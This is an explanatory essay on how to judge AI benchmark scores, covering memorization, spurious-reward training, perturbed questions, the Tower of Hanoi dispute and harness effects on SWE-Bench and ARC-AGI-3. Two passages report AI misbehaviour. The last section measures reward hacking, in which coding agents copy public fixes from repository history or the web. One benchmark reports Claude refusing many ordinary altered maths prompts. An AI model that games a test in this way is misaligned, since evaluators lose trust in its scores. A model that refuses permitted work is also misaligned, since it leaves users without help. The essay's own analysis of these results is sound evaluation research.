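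The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. Evaluators break this assumption if they ask several questions about one passage or count repeated attempts at a question as new questions. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models, warns that the correct standard error can then be more than three times the simple one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an analysis by Messing that found typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If the 1.3 points above were 50% too small, the true figure would be about 2.7, and a 6-point drop would only just remain significant.

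### Sorting questions by date

Scale AI paid its writers and checkers about $180,000 for GSM1k. A cheaper way to get new questions is to use ones that other people publish, such as those from mathematics contests. In a date-split test, researchers compare a model's scores on questions published before its training data cutoff with its scores on questions written later, which it can't have memorised.

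New questions may also be harder than old ones. Comparing models with different training cutoffs helps distinguish this from memorization. Suppose model A's training data end in June and model B's in December. If memorization is inflating their scores, A should do worse on questions from July onwards and B on questions from January onwards. If both do worse from the July questions onwards, those questions were probably harder.

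The method depends on knowing when a model's training data end, including data from later stages of training, which may be newer than the pretraining data. Each generation of models also needs a new set of questions. The 2025 AIME was new to models trained in 2024, but a model trained in 2026 may well have been trained on every problem along with worked solutions.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, used dates to check for memorization more directly. They studied Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba that researchers often use for experiments on mathematical reasoning. They gave a model the first 60% of a question and counted how often it completed the rest word for word. They ran the same test on Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B for comparison. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems from a collection that has been public since 2021.

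| Question set | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% |

In one case, Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model from the same family, was given only the opening of a question about how many positive integers *n* have a certain property. It supplied the missing property, that 2²⁴ is a perfect *n*th power, and then gave the right answer, 7. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model in the table, correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 questions but only 2% of the truncated LiveMathBench questions.

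The AIME's small size matters less for this completion test than for scores, because a model is very unlikely to reproduce the last 40% of a problem by luck. A benchmark can be public for years without a model memorising it, however. Qwen completed the text of only 0.4% of the questions in Minerva Math, a set from 2022.

### Better mathematics from random rewards?

Qwen's memory became important in a dispute about one of the strangest gains in recent AI research. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program grades each attempt by comparing its final answer with the correct one. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, replaced the correct rewards with useless ones. In one version, every attempt had a 50% chance of a reward, whatever the answer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B began with a score of 49.4% on MATH-500, and after 300 steps of training it had improved by this much:

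| What earned a reward | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (random rewards) | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside a box | 13.8 |

With 500 questions, a gain of 21.4 points is about seven standard errors, so it was not a fluke. It is also not what simple theory predicts. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of errors in such rewards, explain that the useful part of the training signal is proportional to

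*J* = 1 − (share of wrong answers rewarded) − (share of right answers not rewarded)

For a fair coin, *J* = 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and the model should drift without getting systematically better.

Shao and colleagues found that random rewards barely improved Llama 3 models or OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, and sometimes made them worse. They therefore looked for something peculiar to Qwen. Qwen2.5-Math often writes its solutions as Python code, although it can't run the code. The share of its answers containing code rose from 65% before training to more than 90% afterwards. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it, so the training may have just reinforced a useful behavior.

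As a rough check, suppose the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same. Raising the share of code from 65% to 90% would then have lifted the total score from 49.4% to 57.6%. Even 100% code would have given only 60.9%, a gain of 11.5 points. The switch to code can therefore account for at most about half of the 21.4-point gain, and the rest must have come from higher accuracy within one or both kinds of answer.

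Wu and colleagues proposed that the training helps the model retrieve memorised answers. To test this, they needed problems that Qwen could not have seen, so they wrote a program that generates random arithmetic. The problems combine whole numbers up to 100, fractions, squares and cubes in calculations of 1 to 20 steps. The answers often run to many decimal places and a model almost never gets them exactly right, so the correct reward gave partial credit:

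*r* = 1 − 0.5 × min(|*a* − *b*|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|*a* − *b*|/|*b*|, 1)

Here *a* is the model's answer and *b* is the correct one, and a tiny constant prevents division by zero. An answer of 201 when the correct answer is 200 earns just under 0.5. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems of a given length and tested it on 300 others.

With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually outperformed the untrained model's best of 16 attempts. With random rewards, training was unstable, and the gains were small on 5-step problems and smaller on 10-step ones. When Wu and colleagues rewarded wrong answers instead of right ones, performance collapsed. They concluded that contamination explains the gains on MATH-500.

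The experiment supports that conclusion less firmly than they claim, because the random arithmetic problems differ from MATH-500 in more than being new. Competition problems take insight and usually have neat answers, while the arithmetic problems take long, exact calculation, and writing Python without running it may not help much with that. Changing the test removed the benefit of memorization, but it may also have removed the benefit of the coding habit.

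Contest problems from 2025 are a closer match. On the AIME of 2024, Shao and colleagues found gains of 15.3 points from correct rewards and 10.2 from random ones. On the AIME of 2025, correct rewards kept a clear advantage, but the other kinds of reward changed the score by only −0.4 to +4.5 points. We would expect this if the model had memorized the older problems, but each contest has only 30 problems, so the difference between 10.2 and 4.5 points amounts to fewer than two problems.

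### What the training brought out

Both teams attribute the effect of random rewards to a detail of the training method. To keep training stable, the method limits how far one update can change the probability of each piece of text, typically to 20% up or down. When rewards are random, the limit on average pushes a probability back up if it has fallen by more than 20%, and back down if it has risen by more than 20%. But a probability of 0.85 can't rise by 20%, since that would take it to 1.02, so it only ever gets the upward push. A probability of 0.5 can reach both limits, so it can be pushed either way. Over many updates, whatever the model was already likely to write becomes even more likely.

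This mechanism would strengthen a memorised answer and a habit of writing code in the same way, so it can't show which of them raised the scores. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) suggests that under random rewards the limit mainly affects how varied the model's output is. It also argues that its training problems are uncontaminated because they don't appear among Qwen's listed sources. But Wu and colleagues found the contamination in the test questions, and using clean training problems doesn't remove it. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) favours the memory explanation and looks for the internal mechanism that switches the model from reasoning to recall.

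A more ordinary explanation is that the starting score was too low. Qwen2.5-Math-7B does much worse when researchers wrap a question in its official chat template, the standard layout for conversations, because this version of the model was never trained on it. Wu and colleagues found that much of the apparent improvement only raised the model to the score it already got without the template. Without the template, the model got 53.6% right even when given only the first 60% of each question, which is more than the 49.4% that Shao and colleagues measured with full questions and the official system prompt. The version of Qwen that had already learned the template gained very little from random rewards.

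Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a similar complaint about a series of papers on reinforcement learning. They argue that if training has improved a model's reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the original model when the original is given a few worked examples in its prompt, which requires no training.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (October 2026) adds to the case that random rewards bring out skills a model already has. Researchers trained a version of OLMo 2 with random rewards on questions made of random pieces of text, so neither the questions nor the rewards could teach it any mathematics. When an instruction to solve a maths problem came before the nonsense, the model's accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The outcome was very different with the nonsense alone. The researchers saw the same pattern in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, so the effect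 isn't as specific to Qwen as it first seemed. The result makes it hard to believe that Qwen's contamination is the whole explanation, though it doesn't rule out memory, since other models might also have seen the test problems in pretraining.

The two sides are now closer. In a February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues write that such gains on Qwen "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". It is still unclear how much of the gains came from remembered answers, how much from the template and how much from the coding habit. A proper test on new questions could isolate the effect of remembered answers. It would need several hundred new problems matched to MATH-500, and researchers would have to test the model before and after training, with and without the template.

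The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends that researchers who test a new training method also run it with random rewards as a control. On MATH-500, researchers using this control would have attributed only 7.7 of the 29.1 points gained to rewarding correct answers.

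## Altering the question while keeping the skill it needs

A perturbation test retests a model on existing questions, altered so that the same skill should still solve them. Each altered question can be compared with its original. The test can also catch habits that a test with new questions misses, because new questions written in the old style reward the same habits. Chase and Ericsson ran this kind of test on SF, the student with the enormous digit span, by giving him digits that could not be running times.

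Take an invented item: Maria has 12 pencils and gives 5 away, so how many are left? The answer is 7. These are the main ways to alter it:

| Change | Altered item | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Names and numbers | Tomas has 31 pencils and gives 14 away. How many are left? | 17 |
| An irrelevant sentence | Maria has 12 pencils. Three are shorter than the rest. She gives 5 away. How many are left? | 7 |
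| Answer options | The same question, with the right option moved from A to C or replaced by "none of these" | C, or "none of these" |
| Rules | In base nine, what is 12 − 5? | 6 |
| A small edit that calls for another method | Maria has 12 pencils and gives at least 5 away. How many different numbers of pencils could she have left? | 8 |

A model that had memorised "7" would get several of these wrong. One that uses every number in the question would also subtract the three short pencils and answer 4.

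Shuffling the answer options exposes a bias toward one option position. Suppose a model can answer 60% of the questions correctly and picks A on the rest. If A is correct on 40% of the rest, the model scores 76%. After a shuffle that makes A correct on 25% of them, it scores 70%, though its ability hasn't changed.

The last two changes in the table fit the definition less well. Working in base nine takes some practice of its own, and counting possibilities is harder than subtracting, so a lower score on these items is weaker evidence of a shortcut.

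### New names and numbers

The best-known perturbation test, *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), altered GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The researchers turned 100 of its questions into templates, so that a program could fill in new names and numbers, and made 50 versions of each. The 25 models they tested scored consistently lower on the 5,000 variants than on the 100 originals. In a further test, adding a clause that looked relevant but wasn't lowered scores by as much as 65%. The researchers concluded that the models were not really reasoning.

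The result for names and numbers has not held up well. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated each model's score on the 100 originals as exact and tested whether its scores on the variants differed from it. Nearly every drop was statistically significant by that test, but a score on 100 questions is far from exact. If a model solves 80% of the variants, its score on the originals has a standard error of up to √(0.8 × 0.2/100), or 4 percentage points, so it could easily score several points higher on the originals by luck. Mirzadeh and colleagues later acknowledged an objection to their choice of test and replied that extensive statistical testing would add little to the paper's main focus. This is hard to accept, because without such testing we can't tell whether the drops were just luck.

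*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) repeated the experiment on 20 of the models, using a statistical method that allows each template its own difficulty. Only eight showed a significant change. The paper also found that the variants contain larger numbers than the original questions, although the original paper had said that the range did not increase significantly. Allowing for the size of the numbers removed the effect in four of those eight models.

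Długosz and colleagues then changed the prompt to find out what was going wrong. When phi-2, a small Microsoft model, wrote a Python function and a computer ran it, its drop disappeared, so it probably struggled with arithmetic. For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, the only explanation they found was reliance on patterns from training.

A drop that isn't statistically significant may still be real, and 100 originals are too few to detect a small one. All 20 models are also small (under 30 billion parameters) and fairly old. Still, the original finding of a consistent drop across 25 models is weaker evidence than it seems, because every model answered the same 100 originals. If those happened to be slightly easier than the variants, all the models' scores would have dropped together.

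### New rules

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4 and other models 11 tasks that each changed an assumption most text makes. One task was to add numbers in base nine, and another was to follow Python programs that number the items in a list from one instead of zero. The models could do some of this, but they did much worse than on the standard versions of the tasks.

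A model might have misunderstood the new rule, so the researchers also asked easier questions to check that it had understood. Models that understood the rule still did better on familiar versions of a task than on unfamiliar ones, but most people would too. Someone who has only added in base ten will be slow and careless in base nine at first, and we wouldn't say that they can't add. The experiment is good evidence that the models' skill depended on practice with the usual rules, but that is a weaker claim than saying they were reciting.

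### Small edits that call for another method

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) starts with 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a large collection of competition problems. Twelve PhD students wrote two new versions of each, editing the problem as little as possible but always changing the answer, so recalling the old answer doesn't help. The original method still solves the "simple" version but not the "hard" one.

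In one original problem, three of ten people around a table are chosen at random, and the solver must find the probability that they sit in consecutive seats, which is 1/12. In the hard version, the three give presentations in a specific order, and the first presenter must sit next to the second and the second next to the third. The three must still sit in consecutive seats, but the second presenter must also be in the middle. This is true of a third of the possible orders, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated the new condition as the old one and answered 1/12.

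These are some of the scores, in per cent:

| Model | Original | Simple | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2 | 7.5 | 5.7 |

All 18 models did worse on the hard versions, but these need deeper mathematics, as Huang and colleagues say, so the drop doesn't reveal a shortcut. The simple versions are a fairer test, and the strongest reasoning models lost almost nothing on them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's drop of 6 points amounts to 17 problems, or about one and a half standard errors if we treat the two scores as independent. Huang and colleagues note that an earlier test on MATH found relative drops of 58% to 80% when the numbers in the problems were changed, and they take the much smaller drops in newer models as a sign of progress.

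MetaMath-13B shows a different pattern. MATH is split into a training part and a test part, and the 279 problems came from both. On problems from the training part, MetaMath's score fell from 32.3% on the originals to 7.3% on the simple versions. On problems from the test part, it scored 5.2% on the originals and 7.8% on the simple versions. It did about equally badly on the edited problems from both parts, so nearly all of its advantage on the original training problems came from memory. Developers are supposed to train on that part, so MetaMath's developers did nothing wrong. This kind of evidence makes a perturbation test convincing because the test part serves as a comparison group.

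Huang and colleagues also read 20 errors from each of two models and attributed 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to misapplied memory, where the model kept an old assumption or method that no longer fitted. Putting the original problem and its solution in the prompt could make this worse, since a model might then miss the small difference between the two problems. A model that makes these errors may have a general method and still be bad at noticing when it doesn't apply.

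### Rewording multiple-choice questions

Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans*, altered only the wording. They took 100 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark that covers 57 academic and professional subjects, and had GPT-4o write two new versions of each. One was a paraphrase. The other was an "indirect" version, which described a person, event or idea instead of naming it. Scores are in per cent:

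| Model | Original | Paraphrase | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.8 | 67.7 | 59.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.9 | 46.9 | 49.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2 | 33.3 | 26.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.7 | 57.3 | 61.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77.1 | 63.5 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 83.3 | 69.8 | 68.8 |
| Average | 61.5 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

The average drop on the indirect versions was 7 points, and Reddy M and Karmakar conclude that a meaningful part of MMLU scores reflects familiar wording. The direction of the effect is plausible, but the evidence is weak. GPT-4o wrote the new versions and did 9 points better on its own paraphrases than on the originals. The paper mentions no human check that the new versions kept the same answer and difficulty. An indirect question also takes an extra step, because the reader first has to work out what it describes. With 100 questions, only the indirect drops for Llama 3.3 and Qwen3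 exceed two standard errors if we treat the scores as independent. The paper's breakdown by subject also gives a larger average drop, 11.5 points, because its average on the originals is higher.

DeepSeek-R1's results are the strangest. It scored 29% on questions with four options, where guessing gives 25%. Reddy M and Karmakar explain this by "distributed memorization", in which the model has stored the gist of MMLU without its wording. A simpler explanation is that the software failed to read the model's answers. DeepSeek-R1 reasons at length before it answers, and the researchers don't report how long its outputs could be or how they extracted its answers.

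In a more direct test of memory from the same study, the researchers hid one wrong option in each of 513 MMLU questions and asked the models to write it out. DeepSeek-R1 never reproduced one exactly, but the other five models did so for 13% to 21% of the questions. Some wrong options are easy to guess, such as the missing number in a series, but a model is unlikely to produce the exact wording of most options without having seen them. The paper's headline figure, that 72.5% of questions trigger signs of memorisation, is much less reliable because it also counts questions where a model filled in a single missing word, which a good reader can often do from context.

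### Results on newer models

Frontier models handle altered questions better, but they still lose points. According to *Brittlebench* (2026), changes that preserve a question's meaning can lower average scores by up to about 21%. Typing errors alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's MMLU score by roughly 2%. This would matter little to most users, but the variation is large enough to reorder models on a leaderboard.

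Harsher alterations separate models more clearly. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 mechanical changes to the text of AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 and tested eight models. Most frontier models were largely unaffected, while open reasoning models lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average. Claude was the exception among the frontier models because it refused many of the altered prompts. Refusals count as wrong answers, but they don't show whether Claude could have solved the problems.

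*AgentPerturb* (October 2026) tests agents by disturbing their interaction with the task rather than rewording the question. Ten frontier models attempted 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks, once normally and again with each of a dozen kinds of disturbance, always with the same harness and grading. Every model did worse with the disturbances. Models with identical normal scores dropped by very different amounts, and the most robust models on one benchmark were not always the most robust on the other. With only 25 normal tasks per benchmark, though, two models can have identical scores without being equally good.

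Most of these tests report a single drop in score. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) argues for altering questions at several strengths instead. Plotting scores against strength would show whether a model gets worse gradually or fails suddenly.

### A drop created by selection

The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) notes that researchers attribute score drops on altered benchmarks to a lack of robustness or to overfitting to public data. But researchers can also accidentally cause a drop through their choice of which questions to alter.

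If researchers alter only the questions a model got right, its score on them can fall even if it used no shortcut. Choosing those questions seems natural because the model can't do worse on the ones it got wrong. But suppose a model has a 0.8 probability of solving each of 1,000 items on any attempt, whether or not the item has been altered. It solves about 800 on its first attempt. When the researchers alter those 800, it solves about 640 of them, so its score on these items drops from 100% to 80%.

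The model had solved some of the 800 items by luck, and it wasn't as lucky on the altered versions. If the researchers had run it again on the 800 originals, it would have solved only about 640 of those too.

In practice some items are easier for a model than others. If *p* is its probability of solving an item, and E stands for the average over all items, the expected drop from selection alone is

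apparent drop = 1 − E[*p*²]/E[*p*]

If *p* is 1 for half the items and 0.6 for the other half, the model still solves 80% on average, but the apparent drop shrinks to 15 points. The drop disappears only if the model solves each item always or never.

Turning off the randomness in a model's output doesn't solve the problem and can hide it. The model may then repeat its right answers whenever the original items are rerun, so its results look stable, but a harmless change of wording can still turn some borderline answers from right to wrong. It would also turn others from wrong to right, but the researchers have left out the items the model originally failed. The safest approach is to alter every item, including those the model failed, and to run the original and altered versions several times each.

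Huang and colleagues compared scores on all 279 problems, so their table avoids this trap. Their examples of misapplied memory are more exposed to it, because they come from problems where a model failed the hard version but solved the original or the simple one. If a model solved each version independently with probability 0.8, then 0.2 × (1 − 0.2²), or 19%, of the problems would fall in that group by chance. The actual shares ranged from 20% to 47%. When the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the problem about the presenters another 20 times, it was right half the time, and only 30% of its mistakes came from falling back on the original problem. That is about 3 of the 20 attempts, so the error does occur, but much less regularly than a single example suggests.

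### Checking whether the new version is harder

Rerunning the original questions controls for luck but not for differences in difficulty. Evaluators can match some features directly, such as the size of the numbers, the length of the question and the number of steps. Other differences are hard to see in advance, so it helps to give both versions to people who have seen neither. If people lose as many points as the model does, the new version is probably just harder or less clear. Zhang and colleagues did this comparison on a small scale for GSM1k.

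Results from real contests can sometimes serve the same purpose. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) point out that people did better on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, while models did worse. That makes it less likely that the 2025 problems were harder, and more likely that the models had seen the 2024 problems. The check isn't perfect, because different people take the contest each year.

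People are a poor guide when an alteration makes a question harder for them for reasons that don't apply to a model, or the reverse. A long calculation may bore a person, and a misspelled word may disrupt a model far more than it would a person. Models that are unlikely to have seen the original questions can help as a second comparison group.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

*The Illusion of Thinking* became famous for a different experiment, in which Shojaee and colleagues at Apple made a puzzle bigger without changing its rules. They tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the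 work. The method stays the same, so a solver who has learned it should be able to solve the puzzle at any size.

The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, did well on small puzzles but failed almost completely on larger ones. On the Tower of Hanoi, they failed at around eight disks. In a river-crossing puzzle, pairs of actors and agents must share a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own is present. The models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, though the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 moves to solve. They also began to write less reasoning as the puzzles approached the size at which they failed. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving skills that generalise.

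The most widely read reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. timkellogg.me (2025) quotes Lawsen saying he meant it as satire. Its objections were serious enough that the Apple researchers responded to several in a revised version of their paper.

Lawsen was right that the river-crossing puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three. Shojaee and colleagues had counted failures on those puzzles against the models. They removed these cases and replied that the models had already failed on smaller puzzles that do have solutions.

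His objection about length is weaker. Lawsen estimated that each move takes about 10 tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write), so a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for a 12-disk solution but not a 13-disk one. He acknowledged that the models failed well before that limit, but suggested that they were stopping deliberately, and quoted an output stating that the list would be cut short. But Shojaee and colleagues report that on eight disks, which take 255 moves, the first illegal or wrong move typically came at around move 40 or 50. Saving space would explain an incomplete list, but not a wrong move within it.

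A replication supports the Apple researchers on this point. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, which removed the problem of length. It still began to fail at around eight disks. Their river crossing results support the critics instead. Gemini easily solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but struggled with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The larger puzzles take up to 200 moves, but the smaller ones allow far fewer valid routes, so size was a poor measure of difficulty.

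Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, and nearly all of their programs worked, though he ran too few trials for firm conclusions. He took this as proof that the models understood the method. Shojaee and colleagues object that such programs are standard and probably appear in the training data, so a model could have recalled one. They had also given models the method in the prompt, and it didn't help. Both findings suggest that the models had trouble carrying out the steps, since they failed even when they had the method.

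Small errors may be one reason that carrying out the steps fails so suddenly. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) points out that a model with an error rate of one in a thousand, which is excellent on most benchmarks, is very likely to fail over thousands of moves. If errors were independent, the model would complete 8 disks 77% of the time, 10 disks 36% of the time and 12 disks less than 2% of the time.

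Independent errors don't fit the results, though. If the first mistake typically comes around move 50, the error rate is about 2% per move, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet should then have solved the 31-move puzzle with five disks only about half the time. In fact it almost always solved it. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also found that independent errors fit their data badly. They propose that small errors in how a model attends to earlier text build up together as a task gets longer, until they cross a threshold and the model writes something wrong. In the simplest version of their formula with two "directions" in which errors can go, the accuracy on a task of length *c* is

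*a* = 1 − e^(−1/(*rc*²))

where *r* measures the noise in the model. With *r* set to 0.0001 for illustration, and *c* to the number of moves in the Tower of Hanoi, the formula gives:

| Disks | Moves | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | more than 99% |
| 6 | 63 | 92% |
| 7 | 127 | 46% |
| 8 | 255 | 14% |
| 9 | 511 | 4% |

The noise is the same in every row, yet accuracy collapses within a few disks because each extra disk doubles the length of the solution. DeepSeek-R1 shows a similar pattern, solving 18% of the eight-disk puzzles and then failing at nine. Shojaee and colleagues showed that it still fails when it always picks the most likely next token, which rules out random word choice as the main cause but not errors inside the model's own calculations. Raju and Netrapalli tested their formula on eight kinds of task with about 200,000 prompts. It usually fitted well but failed completely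 in one case.

Accumulated errors can't easily explain the failures on an 11-move river crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger river crossings are rare on the web, so the models had seen few examples. If so, the models' success on other puzzles would depend partly on familiarity, which is close to what we have been calling a shortcut. But the river crossing also requires more search than the Tower of Hanoi, where a simple rule determines each move, and the study can't separate the two explanations. To separate them, researchers would need puzzles that take the same amount of search but differ in how often they appear in the training data. Renaming the characters wouldn't be enough. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) has since extended the approach to nine puzzles and to newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview,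 but increasing the size of more puzzles doesn't by itself separate familiarity from difficulty.

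## Changing the tools, the test software and the scoring

Evaluators can also keep the model and the items the same and change one condition of the test, such as the harness, the model's access to the web or the way a program grades the answers. If the score changes by more than chance can explain, the new condition caused the change.

Both runs use the same items, so evaluators can pair the results item by item to reduce the noise. If the model solves *b* items only under the first condition and *c* only under the second, out of *n*, then

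difference = (*b* − *c*)/*n*, with a standard error of about √(*b* + *c*)/*n*

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) ran the open model GLM-5.3 on 642 software tasks in several harnesses. Between two of them, the model solved 15 tasks only in the first and 21 only in the second. The difference of 0.9 percentage points has a standard error of 0.9, so it could easily be luck.

### The harness

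The harness often matters more than that. Epoch AI, which measured the differences of up to 15% mentioned earlier, says that weaker models are especially sensitive to it. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, found a clear example on SWE-Bench Pro, the 731-task benchmark that Dan and colleagues later revised. Agents have to change real software, and hidden tests grade the result. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compares Terminus-2, a harness that offers only a command line, with OpenAI's own harness, Codex. Scores are in per cent:

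| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex | OpenAI's reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5 | 54.7 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3 | 50.7 | 54.4 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4 | 52.1 | 52.4 |

In Terminus-2, the largest model beats the smallest by 13.1 points. In Codex, it leads by 2.6 points, which is about one standard error if we treat the scores as independent. Someone who saw only the Terminus-2 scores would think the larger model was much better at programming.

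If a harness added the same number of points to every model, we could simply subtract them. But Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found that a harness can help some models a lot and do little for others, or even hinder them. In CAIS's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% in the plain Terminus-2, which is higher than the 53.4% Anthropic had reported. So Claude beats GPT-5.4 by 6.2 points in CAIS's uniform set-up, while GPT-5.4 wins by 4.3 points if we use the developers' own figures. (The developers' set-ups may have differed in other ways too.)

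Some harness effects are small. Dan and colleagues tested three open models in three harnesses each, and the scores of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 varied by less than two points. But both models solved more than 95% of the tasks in every harness, which left little room for a difference. The scores of Inkling, a weaker model, varied by 7.5 points. A harness can also change the amount of text a model processes far more than its success rate. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev compared harnesses on 50 command-line tasks and found that success rates differed by at most 8 points, while the text processed per solved task differed by up to 40-fold.

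The company hosting a model can affect its score even more than the harness does. Anyone can host an open model, and Epoch AI tested several on the same science questions, GPQA-Diamond, through different hosts. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports from Epoch AI's charts that GLM-4.6 scored around 80% with the best hosts and below 40% with the worst. Some hosts returned errors or cut answers short, and Epoch AI counted errors as wrong answers in this experiment, which it normally tries not to do. Its researchers found that hosts handle new models worst, so a model's early scores may be too low and rise later without any change to the model.

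### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

The largest harness effect on a well-known benchmark comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. Players have to work out the rules and the goal, and they score higher for using fewer actions. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another.

Both results appear in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by the organisation that runs the benchmark. Its Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compresses the conversation when it gets long. The two headline scores come from different reasoning settings, which control how much the model thinks before it acts, so a controlled comparison has to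 go row by row:

| Reasoning setting | Standard (%) | Provider Adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| xhigh | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| high | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| none | 35.2 | 96.7 |

Changing the harness changes Astra's score by 36 points at the highest reasoning setting and by 80 points at "low". The reasoning setting hardly matters in the Provider Adapter, where Astra scores at least 96.7% at every setting.

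Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained why memory matters so much. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Fixing both problems together raised the score of GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games, but that result doesn't show how much each fix contributed.

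ARC Prize defends 62.7% as Astra's score because every model faces the same minimal interface, which makes comparisons between companies fair. It also thinks a future AI with human-level general ability should be able to solve the games under these conditions. OpenAI defends the higher kind of score because it trains its models to keep their reasoning and runs them that way in its products, so removing that reasoning tests the model in a state that few customers would use.

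OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher score, but its argument is good. The memory settings contain no information about the games and should help with any long task, so the extra points don't come from a shortcut. The 99.9% is the better estimate of what Astra can do in these games when deployed as its maker intends, but the 62.7% is the right score to compare with other models' scores in the Standard harness. ARC Prize now reports both scores and names the harness used for each.

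Many reports wrongly compared scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the most widely shared comparison, which TNW's own coverage also used, set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol in the Standard harness. About 55 points of that 92-point gap remain when both models use the Standard harness. The other 37 come from changing Astra's harness and reasoning setting.

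### Taking away access to known answers

Many coding benchmarks use bugs that programmers have already fixed, and the fixes are public. An agent that can access these fixes may copy one instead of writing its own. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising a score by exploiting a weakness in the test instead of doing the task.

At Cursor, a company that makes an AI programming tool, Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, measured the effect by rerunning two benchmarks with the software's history removed and web access restricted. These are some of the scores on SWE-bench Multilingual, in per cent, with each model at its highest listed reasoning setting where it has one:

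| Model | Standard access | Restricted access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2 | 82.0 |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor's own model) | 79.2 | 71.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.8 | 74.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3 | 76.1 |

Opus 4.8 beats Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points with standard access but by only 6.0 with restricted access, so about 60% of the apparent improvement depended on the extra access. The restrictions could also have hurt honest work, for instance by blocking documentation, but Opus 4.6 lost almost nothing under them, which suggests that the tasks are still quite doable without the web.

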